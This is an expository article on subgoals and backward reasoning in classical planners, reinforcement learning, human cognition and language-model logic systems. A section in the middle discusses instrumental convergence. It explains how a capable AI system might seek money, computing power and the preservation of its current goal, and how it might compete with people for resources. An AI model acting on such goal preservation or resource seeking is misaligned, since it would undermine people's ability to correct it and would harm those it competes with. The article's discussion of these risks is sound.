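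Abstraction has also often disappointed on tasks more ordinary than the artificial switch problem. *Friends or Foes?* reports that even hand-made abstractions tend not to improve planners' performance unless the task has huge amounts of irrelevant detail. It also proves that no abstraction method known in planning can improve the best case of a heuristic search. *Abstracting Abstraction in Search with Applications to Planning* notes that abstraction can be very effective, but that few methods, if any, guarantee a saving.

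### Decompositions written by people

Programmers can avoid having to find good subgoals by search if they supply the decompositions themselves. In a *hierarchical task network* (HTN), they write *methods*, each listing the subtasks for one kind of task and the conditions under which the method applies. The planner starts with a task such as "post the letter" and replaces it with the subtasks of a suitable method. It then does the same for each subtask until only actions remain, backtracking if a method fails. SHOP, developed by Dana Nau's group at the University of Maryland, is a well-known planner of this type.

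Suppose a programmer writes one method for posting an unstamped letter: get a stamp, walk to the post box and post the letter. Getting a stamp has two methods: take one from the desk drawer if there is one, or otherwise walk to the shop and buy one. Once the planner has checked the drawer, only one plan is left, whereas forward search had 104 possible sequences even in a version of the problem without a drawer.

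A method can also contain the solution to a conflict between subgoals. For block-stacking, the programmer can write a method that moves every misplaced block to the table, then builds the towers from the bottom up. In Sussman's problem, this produces the three-move plan. The method works for any number of blocks, needs no search and never moves a block more than twice. However, it doesn't always find the shortest plan, because it may put a block on the table when it could have gone straight to its final place.

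The drawback is that someone has to know how to solve the problem and write the methods. If the shop is closed but a colleague has a stamp, the planner won't find the option of borrowing it unless a method includes borrowing. An ordinary planner given the possible actions could find that solution without such a method. Methods can also interact in ways their writers didn't foresee. If methods can call themselves and the planner can interleave their steps freely, no algorithm can decide in every case whether a plan exists. When an HTN planner outperforms an ordinary one, the result therefore reflects both the knowledge in its methods and the benefit of splitting the task.

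### Why hierarchy helps systems that learn

In *reinforcement learning*, a program uses rewards to learn a *policy*, a rule for choosing an action in each state. *Hierarchical* reinforcement learning typically uses an upper policy to choose subgoals and a lower policy to choose the actions that reach them. If the program can observe the full state, a single "flat" policy can in principle be optimal, but hierarchical systems have learned tasks on which flat ones made almost no progress.

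In *Why Does Hierarchy (Sometimes) Work So Well in Reinforcement Learning?*, Nachum, Tang and colleagues (2019) studied this with a simulated four-legged robot. The robot's four tasks involved walking through a U-shaped corridor, pushing an obstacle aside and pushing a small block to a target. The upper policy chose a new target position every ten time steps. Choosing positions this way might make learning easier, since there are fewer decisions to learn from and a position is more meaningful than a force on a joint. Or it might improve exploration, because a robot that moves its joints at random mostly stays near its starting point, while one that heads for random positions sees much more of its surroundings.

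To separate these explanations, Nachum and colleagues trained a flat "shadow" agent on experience that was 70% its own and 30% from a hierarchical agent. The shadow agent benefited from the hierarchical agent's exploration but had no subgoals. When it learned from rewards summed over three steps instead of one, it did about as well as the hierarchical agent on three tasks and slightly worse on the corridor.

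They then tried to reproduce the exploration without any hierarchy. One system switched at random between one agent that pursued the reward and one that headed for random positions. Another switched between five agents that all pursued the reward. Each matched the hierarchical system on three of the four tasks, although not the same three. Nachum and colleagues concluded that most of the benefit came from exploration. But they tested only a few designs and tasks, and didn't examine whether hierarchy helps a system transfer what it has learned to new tasks. *Hierarchical Behaviour Spaces* (Matthews, Kanervisto and colleagues, 2026), which used a different method on the dungeon game NetHack, similarly concluded that hierarchy helped through exploration rather than long-term reasoning.

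But exploration can't explain every gain, because subgoals can also help in *offline* learning, where a program learns from a fixed set of recordings and doesn't explore. In *Flattening Hierarchies with Policy Bootstrapping*, Zhou and Kao (2025) report that on one large maze, the hierarchical method HIQL succeeded 90% of the time and a comparable flat method 16%. They argue that nearby goals are easier to learn from because the recordings contain many good examples of how to reach a nearby place but few of how to reach a particular distant one. It is also hard to tell which of two small movements is better when the goal is distant.

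Zhou and Kao then used subgoals to train a flat policy, which learned to choose the actions that a policy for nearby goals would choose. It scored higher than HIQL on 14 of 20 datasets and was at most three percentage points behind on the others. In the largest maze for a humanoid robot, where a route can take 3,000 steps, it succeeded 35% of the time, compared with 12% for HIQL. The subgoals were useful during training, but the robot didn't need to choose any while moving.

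More data doesn't remove the difficulty of long tasks. In *Horizon Reduction Makes RL Scalable*, Park, Frans and colleagues (2025) trained offline methods on up to a billion recorded steps, about a thousand times the usual amount. Four standard flat methods failed completely on the hardest task, in which a robot arm moves cubes one after another, and a network up to 35 times larger didn't solve it either. Park and colleagues blame errors that accumulate because many of these methods estimate the value of one state from the estimated value of the next. They also argue that the right action for a distant goal is a complicated function of the current state. Adding up rewards over several steps, without using subgoals, helped on many tasks, but only methods with a hierarchical policy had any success on the cube task. The only method to make real progress on all four tasks combined multi-step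 rewards with a hierarchical policy, though it didn't master them all.

### Learned subgoals in search

Learned subgoals can also guide a search. *What Matters in Hierarchical Search for Combinatorial Reasoning Problems?* (Zawalski, Góral and colleagues, 2024) compared two programs that search through subgoals with three that search through single actions, on Rubik's Cube, Sokoban, sliding-tile puzzles and proofs of inequalities. All the programs learned from about 500,000 solved examples per task and used the same heuristic where they needed one. The researchers counted every state a program visited, including those between subgoals. Some earlier studies had counted only the subgoals, which makes subgoal search seem to visit fewer states than it does.

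When the training examples came from several solvers, subgoal search outperformed action-by-action search by a wide margin on Rubik's Cube and the sliding-tile puzzles. When they came from one solver, the gap disappeared. Zawalski and colleagues attribute this to the quality of the heuristic, which estimates how far a state is from the goal. Solvers that take routes of very different lengths provide conflicting evidence about that distance. Action-by-action search uses the estimates at every step, while subgoal search uses them only every few steps.

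They tested the explanation by adding random errors to the heuristic. The success rate of one action-by-action program fell from nearly 100% to as low as zero, while that of the better subgoal program hardly changed. A simplified mathematical model gives similar results. With perfect distance estimates, both kinds of search progress equally fast per action. With large errors, single-action search advances 0.025 steps towards the goal per action, and search with eight-step subgoals advances 0.175, seven times as much. The experiment added no errors to the network that proposes subgoals, so it shows that subgoals protect against bad distance estimates, but not that a program can cope with bad subgoals.

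Subgoals also helped when there were many similar actions. When Zawalski and colleagues gave the Rubik's Cube programs 100 copies of every move, the success rates of the action-by-action programs fell below 35%, while subgoal search was largely unaffected. In Sokoban, a move can make the puzzle unsolvable, for example by pushing a crate into a corner. These dead ends made up 14% to 22% of the states that action-by-action search visited, compared with 9% to 13% for subgoal search.

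Subgoals that are too far apart are hard to predict. On Sokoban boards unlike those in training, one program performed well with its normal distance between subgoals, but its performance collapsed when that distance doubled because it proposed states that were impossible or out of reach. Searching over single actions avoids this problem because every available action is a legal move. *Structure-Induced Information for Rerooting Levin Tree Search* (2026) similarly warns that search with generated subgoals depends heavily on their quality. Its own method represents subtasks implicitly by starting new searches from states it has already reached, and this scaled substantially better.

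In a two-level system, the lower level may also pursue a bad subgoal without detecting the problem. *Chain-of-Goals Hierarchical Policy for Long-Horizon Offline Goal-Conditioned RL* (2026) describes this as a structural weakness of most hierarchical methods, because the lower policy has no information about the final goal. Even a good subgoal can become outdated while the system pursues it. Liu and Jing (2026), in *On Semi-Markov Suboptimality in Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning*, show that committing to a subtask until it ends can reduce performance both when the system acts and when it learns, and that changing when a system may interrupt a subtask can recover some of the lost performance.

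How a hierarchy is implemented can therefore matter almost as much as having one. In an experiment from *What Matters in Orchestrating Robot Policies* (2026), a robot had to put fruit in the right place. A model that turned images and instructions directly into movements placed 3 of 15 pieces correctly. With a planner above it, the system placed 9 using simple default settings and 12 using settings chosen through earlier experiments. Each system had only five trials, so the difference between 9 and 12 could easily be chance.

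### What a subgoal inherits from its goal

Sussman's problem shows that achieving a subgoal isn't always useful. Achieving "A on B" helps only if it doesn't make "B on C" harder. Philosophers and AI safety researchers draw a related distinction between *terminal* goals, which an agent pursues for their own sake, and *instrumental* goals, which it pursues because they help with something else. Arbital's *Terminal versus instrumental goals / values / preferences* adds that, unlike terminal value, instrumental value depends on what happens later.

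Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Instrumental Goals Are a Different and Friendlier Kind of Thing than Terminal Goals*, argue that instrumental goals are safer than terminal goals because they come with implicit constraints. Someone who cares only about baking a chocolate cake doesn't mind if the oven melts ten minutes after the cake is done. But if they have to buy cocoa powder first, they do mind breaking the eggs in their rush to the shop, because the rest of the recipe still has to work.

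In a restaurant, the constraints are broader. A chef who bakes a cake to help the restaurant succeed doesn't know what the next customers will order, so the chef has reason not to waste ingredients or damage tools. Other chefs are working at the same time, so it also helps to be predictable and to put the eggs back where others will look for them. Wentworth and Lorell compare this with *corrigibility*, roughly an AI system's tendency not to resist correction or get in people's way. They suggest building an AI whose goals are all instrumental, with no terminal goal. It would avoid interfering with resources and conditions that many other agents need, and would keep its actions visible to them.

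The main difficulty is that a subgoal inherits constraints only from the goal it serves. Wentworth and Lorell acknowledge that the chef might be willing to harm a taxi driver in another city, whose work makes no difference to the restaurant. They hope that protecting widely useful resources would extend the chef's consideration to almost everyone. But the taxi driver and the restaurant may need the same money or fuel, and it is unclear how the system should decide between them without a higher goal. A system also doesn't respect implicit constraints automatically. The early planners were given both parts of Sussman's goal, but they worked on only one at a time and so pursued it in ways that interfered with the other.

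The idea that very different goals lead to the same subgoals has a more worrying use in AI safety, where it is called *instrumental convergence*. A planner working backward from baking a cake, repairing a roof or funding a hospital will soon reach the subgoal of having money. AISafety.info's *What is instrumental convergence?* says that a sufficiently capable AI system would probably pursue similar instrumental goals, such as improving its own reasoning, whatever its terminal goal. *Terminal Goals and Instrumental Goals*, an online supplement to the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that people may therefore be able to predict some of a superintelligent system's instrumental goals even if they can't predict its terminal ones. If such a system treated people's needs as irrelevant to its terminal goal, it could compete with them for resources.

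One of the predicted subgoals is to keep one's present goal, because an agent that stops wanting something is less likely to bring it about. *A timing problem for instrumental convergence* (2025) argues that instrumental rationality alone doesn't require an agent to keep its goal, only to take the necessary means to the goals it has. An agent that gives up a goal needn't violate this requirement, since it can take those means while it has the goal and no longer has to afterwards. A defender of the prediction can reply that an agent deciding whether to change its goal would judge the consequences by its current goal, and would usually see that changing it leads to a worse result. The objection also concerns only goal preservation, so many different goals could still give an agent reason to acquire money, computing power or other resources.

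## How people work backward and choose subgoals

Someone walking from work to a post office they rarely visit may head first for a café they know, because the rest of the route is easy from there. The walk may be slightly longer, but it takes less thought to plan. Correa, Ho and colleagues (2023) use this example in *Humans decompose tasks by trading off utility and computational cost* to introduce a theory of how people choose subgoals. They propose that people accept a somewhat worse plan if it saves enough planning effort.

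### Trading a shorter route for easier planning

The theory has three levels. The lowest, *action-level planning*, uses a search algorithm to look for a route from the current state to a subgoal. The middle level, *subtask-level planning*, chooses which subgoals to visit on a particular trip and in what order. The highest, *task decomposition*, chooses one set of subgoals for all the trips a person might make in an environment. For example, a café on the way to the post office, the bank and the station is a better subgoal than a café on the way to only one of them.

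Each level depends on the one below, because the value of a subgoal depends on how hard it is to plan a route to it and onward from it. For one stretch of a trip, the theory maximises:

value = − (length of the route) − (time the search takes)

If the algorithm can produce different routes or take different amounts of time, the formula uses the average. The value of a trip is the sum of the values of its stretches, and the value of a set of subgoals is the average over all trips, weighted by how likely each trip is.

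Suppose the direct route to the post office has 6 steps and takes 20 units of time to find, for a value of −26. The route through the café has 7 steps, and its two shorter searches take 5 and 6 units, for a value of −18. The café is the better choice despite the extra step. The formula counts a unit of planning time the same as a step, which the researchers assumed rather than measured.

The best subgoal also depends on the search algorithm. Breadth-first search keeps a record of the states it has visited, so it examines each one only once. *Resource-rational Task Decomposition to Minimize Planning Costs* (Correa, Ho and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a grid where this search visits 49 squares without a subgoal and 26 with the best one. The subgoal saves about half the visits, far less than the 99.7% saving in the twelve-step example above, which counted every sequence of actions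 separately. On an open grid, doubling the distance roughly quadruples the number of squares within reach, so two searches over half the distance cover about half as many squares as one long search.

*Iterative deepening* searches to a depth of one step, then starts again with a limit of two steps, then three, and so on. It stores only the current path, but it visits the same states many times. A subgoal at the midpoint also reduces the computation this search needs. Iterative deepening resembles a method that the psychologist Adriaan de Groot observed in chess players.

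A midpoint can lengthen the search for a *random walk*, which moves to a random neighbouring state until it reaches the goal. A walk along the sides of a square from one corner to the opposite one takes four steps on average. If the walker must first visit a particular one of the other two corners, it takes three steps on average to get there and another three to reach the goal. The midpoint adds two steps because without it the walker could also have reached the goal through the other corner.

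### Two rival theories

Solway, Diuk and colleagues (2014), in *Optimal Behavioral Hierarchy*, judge a decomposition by how short it makes the descriptions of solutions to many tasks. In a building with four rooms, "go to the east door" can be part of many routes, so it is worth storing as a routine. The best decomposition gives the shortest total description of the routes and the routines they use. They proved that this decomposition also minimises the geometric mean of the number of trial-and-error attempts needed to find a solution. In their simulation, a program with routines for reaching the doorways learned a route much faster than one without routines, but a program with routines for reaching the corners of the rooms learned much more slowly than either.

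They then tested whether people find such decompositions. Forty participants learned the layout of a town with ten locations by seeing which three locations were next to each one, without ever seeing a map. The participants then chose a site for a bus stop they could ride to from anywhere. The town had two halves joined at a bottleneck, and after adjusting for chance, the two bottleneck locations were the first choice 4.4 times as often as the others. In another experiment, 21 people were quicker to judge correctly whether a location was on the shortest route when that location was a bottleneck.

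Solway and colleagues found a similar preference in the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle in which people move a stack of discs without placing any disc on a smaller one. The best decomposition divides the puzzle's states into three regions according to the position of the largest disc. Of 35 participants, 17 mostly chose a solution that crossed one boundary between regions, and seven mostly chose an equally short one that crossed two.

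The planning-cost theory doesn't explain all of these results. When Correa and colleagues applied it to the bus-stop town using breadth-first search, no subgoal reduced the computation needed for planning. They suggest that people may choose a bus stop differently from a planning subgoal. This is plausible, since a bus stop reduces walking rather than planning.

The other rival theory is that people group states into clusters. *Discovery of hierarchical representations for efficient planning* (Tomov, Yagati and colleagues, 2020) assumes that the environment has hidden groups of states, with many connections within groups and few between them. People infer the most probable grouping from experience. They can then plan a route from cluster to cluster and work out the details within each cluster when they get there. With an efficient nine-level hierarchy, a planner needs about 19 units of time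 and memory to start on a route among a billion states, compared with a billion units without a hierarchy. The planner still has to work out the later steps along the way, and it may miss a shortcut that the map of clusters leaves out.

Tomov and colleagues also predict that people's tasks and rewards affect the clusters. In one of their experiments, the tasks alone led participants to form different clusters on a map whose layout suggested none. These clusters helped with some new tasks and hindered others. The planning-cost theory also takes the mix of tasks into account, so it could explain some of these results. It has more difficulty explaining the finding that people generalise rewards from one state to others in the same cluster.

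### Testing the theories on people

On a map with an obvious bottleneck, the best subgoals are almost the same under all three theories. To find maps on which the theories differ, Correa and colleagues examined all 11,117 possible connected maps with eight locations and two-way links. They calculated how useful each location would be as the only subgoal if every combination of start and goal were equally likely.

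With iterative deepening, the theory's scores correlated well with *betweenness centrality*, which measures how often a location lies on the shortest paths between other locations. In a row of five locations, A–B–C–D–E, C lies between four of the ten possible pairs, B and D each lie between three, and A and E lie between none. With a random walk, the scores were closer to *degree centrality*, the number of neighbours a location has. In the row of five, B, C and D all have two neighbours, so degree doesn't distinguish C from B and D.

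The researchers drew 30 maps at random from the 1,676 that suited the experiment's design. Of the 952 people who finished, the researchers kept the 806 whose routes met an efficiency standard set in advance. Each participant learned one map by making 30 longer trips, mixed with short trips between neighbouring locations. The locations appeared as icons in random positions around a circle, so distance on the screen gave no clue to the route. During a trip, participants saw only the links from their current location, though the full set of links appeared periodically between trips.

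For each of ten pairs of start and goal locations, they then chose a location they would visit along the way. For the same ten pairs, they chose a location they would set as a subgoal, or clicked on the goal if they would not set one. Finally, they chose one location they would use for instant teleportation if they had to do the task again.

Correa and colleagues used each theory's scores to predict these answers and compared the predictions with random guessing. Higher numbers in the table mean a better fit.

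| Predictor | Subgoal question | "Along the way" question | Teleportation question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Betweenness centrality | 5,598 | 4,666 | 307 |
| Planning cost, iterative deepening | 5,183 | 3,941 | 156 |
| Planning cost, breadth-first search | 4,413 | 3,403 | 55 |
| Shortest description of solutions | 3,930 | 3,073 | 114 |
| Inferred clusters | 3,679 | 3,056 | 102 |
| Number of earlier visits | 3,223 | 2,673 | 103 |
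| Degree centrality | 2,534 | 1,923 | 116 |
| Planning cost, random walk | 687 | 1,822 | 40 |

Betweenness centrality predicted the answers best on all three questions. The preregistered analysis compared only the planning-cost theory with iterative deepening and the shortest-description theory, so the result for betweenness is more exploratory. The two rival theories may also be at a disadvantage because they divide a map into regions without directly specifying a subgoal. When a route crosses a boundary, the subgoal could be the last location on one side or the first on the other, and the score depends on which one the researchers choose.

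The subgoals people named were only modestly related to the routes they took. When several routes were equally short, participants' earlier routes were consistent with the subgoals they later named 75.4% of the time, compared with 70.5% for a random choice among the shortest routes. The two measurements were minutes apart, which may have weakened the link. People who named subgoals more often also took shorter routes, but the experiment can't show that the subgoals were the reason. It also can't show how often people set subgoals without prompting, because the instructions suggested that subgoals might help.

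Betweenness may predict people's choices because it approximates the subgoals that reduce planning. But calculating it exactly requires finding the shortest paths between all pairs of locations, which is far more work than planning one trip. People might instead estimate it from how often they have visited each location. To test this, Correa and colleagues used the short trips to send people to less-visited locations. The number of visits predicted people's answers much less well than betweenness did.

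Alternatively, people may acquire the preference while learning to find good routes. In *Learning to Decompose*, Li and McClelland (2025) trained neural networks to predict shortest paths on the same 30 maps. When several paths were equally short, the training examples included each equally often. The networks still came to prefer paths through locations with high betweenness, including on trips they hadn't seen in training. These locations appear in the solutions to many different trips, so the networks learned to favour them without calculating betweenness. The effect was small, but it persisted when the experiment balanced how often each location appeared. It did not emerge in networks trained on random walks. People may learn in a similar way, although the experiment tested only networks.

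### Forward and backward reasoning in physics

People often plan a long journey in the same order as the traveller from Leeds to Lisbon. Tomov and colleagues report that most people, when asked how they would get from Cambridge to an ice cream shop in Lugo, Spain, think first of a flight, then of a taxi to the airport, then of walking to the taxi. The direction of reasoning is easier to study in physics problems, where researchers can infer it from the order in which solvers state their equations.

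Suppose a force of 10 newtons pushes a 2-kilogram trolley from rest for 3 seconds, and the problem asks for its final speed. Two equations are enough:

- acceleration = force ÷ mass
- speed = acceleration × time

A person working forward uses the known force and mass to calculate an acceleration of 5 metres per second squared, then uses that to calculate a speed of 15 metres per second. A person working backward starts with the equation for speed. The acceleration in it is unknown, so finding it becomes a subgoal, and the person then chooses the equation that relates acceleration to force and mass. Both people use the same equations but choose them in the opposite order.

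In 1980, Jill Larkin, John McDermott, Dorothea Simon and Herbert Simon reported in *Science* that physics experts tended to work forward and novices backward. Such studies record people thinking aloud and note the order in which they produce equations. A companion paper, *Models of competence in solving physics problems* (Larkin, McDermott and colleagues, 1980), describes two computer models that accounted well for the order in which people applied physical principles.

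In *Expertise in Problem Solving*, Chi, Glaser and Rees (1981) explain that the novice model selects an equation containing the wanted quantity, matches its variables to the problem and then tries to use it. The expert model selects an equation in which all quantities but one are known, and immediately treats the remaining one as known too. An earlier pair of models by Simon and Simon (1978) reproduced the choices of one expert and one novice quite well, although both models had essentially the same equations. A novice can therefore know all of the expert's formulas and still work in a different order.

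The usual explanation is that experts have stored many patterns, each with the action to take when it appears. Hambrick (1998), summarizing the *Science* paper, gives the example of a rule for calculating acceleration whenever the initial speed, final speed and time are known. The expert states the result, often without mentioning the equation, while the novice has to recall the equation and work out how to use it.

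In 1981, Larkin published a program that shows how practice could produce such rules. It starts as Barely Able, which works backward. Each time it succeeds in using an equation, it stores a rule for calculating the same quantity whenever the same information is available. As these rules accumulate, it becomes More Able, which works forward. Chi and colleagues note that the program learns each rule after a single success, which is unrealistic for people, and that it can't combine several steps into one, as experts often do.

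Studies of chess also suggest that experts rely on stored patterns. De Groot found that masters and novices searched to about the same depth, but masters remembered a position far better after seeing it for five seconds. The advantage disappeared when later researchers placed the pieces at random.

The difference in direction between experts and novices in the physics studies depends partly on the problem. Chi and colleagues report that experts return to means-ends analysis and careful planning when problems get harder. Larkin later gave five physicists a simple-looking but difficult problem. Two recognised the right approach immediately, but the other three tried at least two approaches before finding one that didn't lead to a contradiction. Textbook exercises also favour forward reasoning because they usually provide few quantities that the solution doesn't need.

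The comparison also depends on who counts as a novice. Students who have taken a college course often use the same general strategy as experts, while people with only a few hours' training may not. In a study of software design by Jeffries, Turner, Polson and Atwood (1981), both experts and trained novices divided the system into modules and then into smaller modules, but a participant with very little training started writing code almost immediately.

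Finally, the order of equations doesn't show everything a person thought before writing the first one. Experts often begin by analysing the situation without equations, a stage the early models mostly left out. Chi and colleagues suggest that experts first recognise the type of problem and then apply a stored solution method for it. In their studies, experts classified problems by the underlying physics, while novices focused more on surface features, such as whether there was a sloping plane. An expert may therefore be following a plan based on a known method, even if the equations look like simple forward chaining.

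### Solving a problem without learning from it

Larkin's program learns to work forward by succeeding at working backward, but the psychologist John Sweller argued that working backward towards a specific goal can interfere with learning in people. Someone using means-ends analysis has to keep track of the goal, the present state, the difference between them and any unfinished subgoals. This takes up *working memory*, the limited capacity for holding and using information, and leaves less of it for noticing which steps work in which situations. Sweller called the demand on this capacity *cognitive load*.

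Sweller and Levine (1982) tested a similar idea using mazes in *Effects of Goal Specificity on Means-Ends Analysis and Learning*. Some participants knew where the exit was and others didn't. Those who knew could try to get closer to it at each turn, but they learned less about the maze's structure. Researchers can make the same change in physics and geometry problems by replacing an instruction such as "find angle x" with "find as many angles as you can". In 1983, Sweller, Mawer and Ward reported that problems without a specific goal helped students develop more expert-like methods. This benefit became known as the *goal-free effect*.

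In the trolley problem, a student without a specific goal might notice that force and mass are known, calculate the acceleration, and then use it to calculate the speed. The student practises the same forward rules that experts seem to have, and needs to consider only the known quantities and an equation that fits them.

Sweller (1988), in *Cognitive Load During Problem Solving*, supported the explanation with a computer model and an experiment. The model of means-ends analysis held more items in working memory and used more rules than the goal-free model. In the experiment, students solved trigonometry problems and also reproduced earlier problems and solutions from memory. Students with a specific goal made more mistakes on the memory task, which suggests that solving the problems had left them less capacity for remembering. Ayres and Sweller (1990) found that students solving two-step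 geometry problems made more errors on the intermediate angle than on the final one. This fits the idea that the load is heaviest while people work on a subgoal.

Later experiments found the effect in other settings but raised doubts about the explanation. In *The Impact of Goal Specificity on Strategy Use and the Acquisition of Problem Structure*, Vollmeyer, Burns and Holyoak (1996) used a simulated aquarium in which conditions such as temperature and salt affected several species. Participants who had to produce particular population levels learned less about how the system worked than those who were free to explore it. They could reach the levels they had practised but did worse with a new target. Vollmeyer and colleagues attributed this to strategy, because people without a target were more likely to test hypotheses about the system. Lower cognitive load might make such testing easier,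 so both explanations could be true, but the result alone doesn't show that load was the cause.

Paas, Camp and Rikers (2001) used mazes again and found that removing the specific goal especially helped older adults, which would be expected if limited working memory were part of the problem. In school exercises, though, a student who calculates every possible angle may also get more practice than one who calculates only the angle requested, so a fair comparison has to control for the number of calculations or the time spent.

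The method also works only on problems with few possible steps. A geometry diagram has a limited number of angles, and most of them are worth finding. In a large program or a long proof, a learner without a goal could produce correct but useless results indefinitely.

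## How well language models work backward

Classical programs can chain backward only over rules and facts in a fixed notation. Language models can read ordinary sentences, but they write from left to right, and the reasoning in their training data probably runs mostly from premises to conclusions.

### Backward chaining one question at a time

Kazemi, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *LAMBADA*, let a conventional program run the search and used a language model to interpret the sentences. Suppose the firm with the van had set out its rules in a staff memo. A classical program can't match "Ana works here" with a rule about employees because the words differ, but a language model can. For each goal, the program calls the model in up to four roles:

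- *Fact Check* picks the fact most relevant to the goal and decides whether it settles the goal. If it doesn't, the program removes that fact and tries once more.
- *Rule Selection* identifies the conclusion of each rule and decides which conclusions match the goal.
- *Goal Decomposition* turns the conditions of a matching rule into subgoals.
- *Sign Agreement* decides whether the rule's conclusion affirms the goal or denies it.

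If the goal is that Ana may take the van, Fact Check finds no fact that settles it, so Rule Selection and Goal Decomposition replace it with the same two subgoals as before. The program repeats this for each subgoal, up to a maximum depth. If the memo said that such drivers may *not* take the van, Sign Agreement would detect the negation, and proving the conditions would disprove the goal. When several rules match, the program tries the shortest first because it probably has the fewest conditions. The program returns "proved", "disproved" or "unknown".

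Kazemi and colleagues used PaLM 540B, a large Google model of the time, and gave it a few worked examples for each role. They tested it on logic puzzles that require up to five steps. On the hardest puzzles in ProofWriter, a collection of artificial facts and rules, LAMBADA was 44% more accurate than chain of thought. The gain was 37% on the longest PrOntoQA puzzles and 43% on ParaRules, whose sentences people rewrote in more natural English. These are relative gains, so an increase from 50% to 72% would count as 44%.

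On ProofWriter, chain of thought struggled mainly with goals that the facts neither prove nor disprove. Its accuracy was competitive when those goals were excluded, but when the researchers read 50 of its correct answers to five-step puzzles, they found a valid proof in only 28%. In 48%, the model had made up facts or rules, most of which gave it a shortcut to the right answer. LAMBADA's proofs were mostly valid.

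LAMBADA also outperformed Selection-Inference, a forward method that repeatedly picks some facts and rules and draws one new conclusion from them. On five-step puzzles, Selection-Inference needed 11.8 times as many calls to the model as LAMBADA. But Selection-Inference often repeated conclusions it had already drawn, which a better forward method could avoid. LAMBADA still used many more calls than chain of thought, which needs only one.

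Having a program manage the search seems to matter more than writing the proof backward. Kazemi and colleagues also gave the model example proofs written backward, from the goal to the facts, and let it write its own chain of thought the same way. Its answers were about as accurate overall as with forward proofs, but its proofs were much worse. In LAMBADA, the program keeps track of the open subgoals, so the model never has to write a long backward argument.

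The modules' reliability depends on the model that runs them. Rule Selection made the most errors, followed by Goal Decomposition. With a smaller version of PaLM (62 billion parameters), Fact Check and Rule Selection became much less accurate, perhaps because both require comparing the goal with many sentences at once. With the 8-billion-parameter version, some modules were only slightly more accurate than guessing.

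### When forward search does better

Three years later, *LogicTree* (He and Roy, 2025) compared LAMBADA with stronger forward methods, using the same newer models for each. He and Roy checked the proofs by hand and counted a puzzle as solved only if every step was valid. The table gives the percentage of puzzles each method solved across five collections.

| Method | Direction | GPT-4o-mini | GPT-4o | Llama 3.3 70B |
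|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chain of thought | forward | 51.2 | 72.0 | 73.6 |
| Selection-Inference | forward | 55.8 | 70.4 | 70.6 |
| LAMBADA | backward | 65.5 | 81.6 | 81.1 |
| Tree of thoughts | forward | 66.5 | 83.1 | 83.4 |
| LogicTree | forward | 75.7 | 95.6 | 93.2 |

Tree of thoughts explores several lines of reasoning as branches of a tree. LogicTree does the same in smaller steps. It starts from a fact, finds the rules the fact could help trigger, looks for any missing conditions and draws at most one conclusion at a time. It stores every conclusion so that other branches can use it.

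Working forward can't explain all of LogicTree's large lead over LAMBADA. When He and Roy removed the store of conclusions, LogicTree's score with GPT-4o fell from 97.0% to 90.0% on ProofWriter and from 99.0% to 88.0% on a harder version of PrOntoQA, where LAMBADA scored 93.5%. Comparing LAMBADA with tree of thoughts is a fairer test of direction, and tree of thoughts scored only 1.0 to 2.3 percentage points higher on average.

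He and Roy give two main reasons for LAMBADA's lower accuracy. First, the model makes more mistakes per inference when it works backward. On 100 ProofWriter puzzles, LAMBADA selected relevant facts and rules more accurately than tree of thoughts but reasoned less accurately with them. Second, LAMBADA needs more steps, which gives it more chances to make a mistake. With GPT-4o, it took an average of 21.5 steps per puzzle, compared with 15.7 for tree of thoughts. The number of steps can't be decisive, though, because LogicTree took 20.3 and was far more accurate than either.

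They also explain why backward search takes longer. A conclusion reached by forward reasoning is proven as soon as the program derives it, so it can be useful even if the current branch fails. But a subgoal stays unproven until the search reaches the facts. A backward search may also have to try to prove both the goal and its negation, since failing to prove one doesn't establish the other.

He and Roy's last explanation is that backward search branches more. Suppose the goal requires Dave to be both blue and cold, and five rules could establish each condition. By their count, a backward search has 5 × 5 = 25 combinations to consider, whereas a forward search that starts from two facts with five applicable rules each has only 5 + 5 = 10 paths. The backward count seems too high for LAMBADA, which proves the conditions one at a time and moves on as soon as one rule works, so it would try at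 most ten rules at this level. The combinations matter more when the conditions share an unknown, as in "someone is blue and cold", because a person who meets the first condition may fail the second.

Other evidence favours working backward. In *From Hypothesis to Premises*, Li, Cheng and colleagues (2025) built a system that translates the clearest sentences into formal logic, assumes the conclusion is true and looks for premises that would support it. When they replaced the backward reasoning with a forward chain of thought and kept the step that checks the reasoning, GPT-4's accuracy fell on all five test sets, by 4.0 to 8.2 percentage points and by an average of 5.7.

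The two studies don't necessarily contradict each other. Li and colleagues compared backward reasoning with a forward chain of thought, which LAMBADA also beat in He and Roy's tests. Li and colleagues also scored only the answers, and a model can get the answer right with a bad proof, as the backward proofs in the LAMBADA study show. Overall, backward chaining seems better than a single forward chain of thought, and about equal to or slightly worse than a forward tree search.

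### Planning from the goal

The logic systems differ in more than direction, so it is hard to tell how much direction matters. Ren, Ichter and Majumdar (2024), in *Thinking Forward and Backward*, ran a cleaner test. They gave GPT-4o the same planning problems with different instructions about where to start. There were three types of problem:

- In *graph planning*, the model had to find the shortest path between two points in a network of 10 or 12, given a list of connections. The shortest path always had five points, including the start and the goal. In a directed graph, the connections are one-way.
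- In *array transformation*, it had to turn one list of numbers into another with operations such as reversing the list, repeating it or shifting every number one place.
- In *Blocksworld*, it had to rearrange four coloured blocks, much as in the block problems above.

In the backward condition, GPT-4o wrote the plan in reverse. If the shortest path from point 1 to point 3 was 1, 5, 2, 3, it had to write 3, 2, 5, 1. In every condition, the model had up to six attempts, checked its own candidate plans and submitted one. A program then tested whether that plan was correct. Each figure in the table is the percentage of successes in 200 trials, with a standard error of at most 3.5 points.

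| Problem | Forward | Backward | Flipped | Forward and backward | Forward and flipped |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undirected graph, 12 points | 82.5 | 74.5 | 84.5 | 91.0 | 93.5 |
| Directed graph, 12 points | 62.5 | 29.0 | 67.0 | 76.0 | 80.0 |
| Directed graph, 10 points, more connections | 69.5 | 23.5 | 64.0 | 68.5 | 86.5 |
| Array: shift, reverse, swap | 50.0 | 36.0 | 52.0 | 46.0 | 56.0 |
| Array: repeat, cut, reverse, swap | 53.5 | 52.0 | 53.0 | 54.5 | 56.5 |
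| Blocksworld | 39.5 | 20.5 | 34.5 | 27.0 | 48.5 |

In the last two columns, each attempt used one of the two methods at random.

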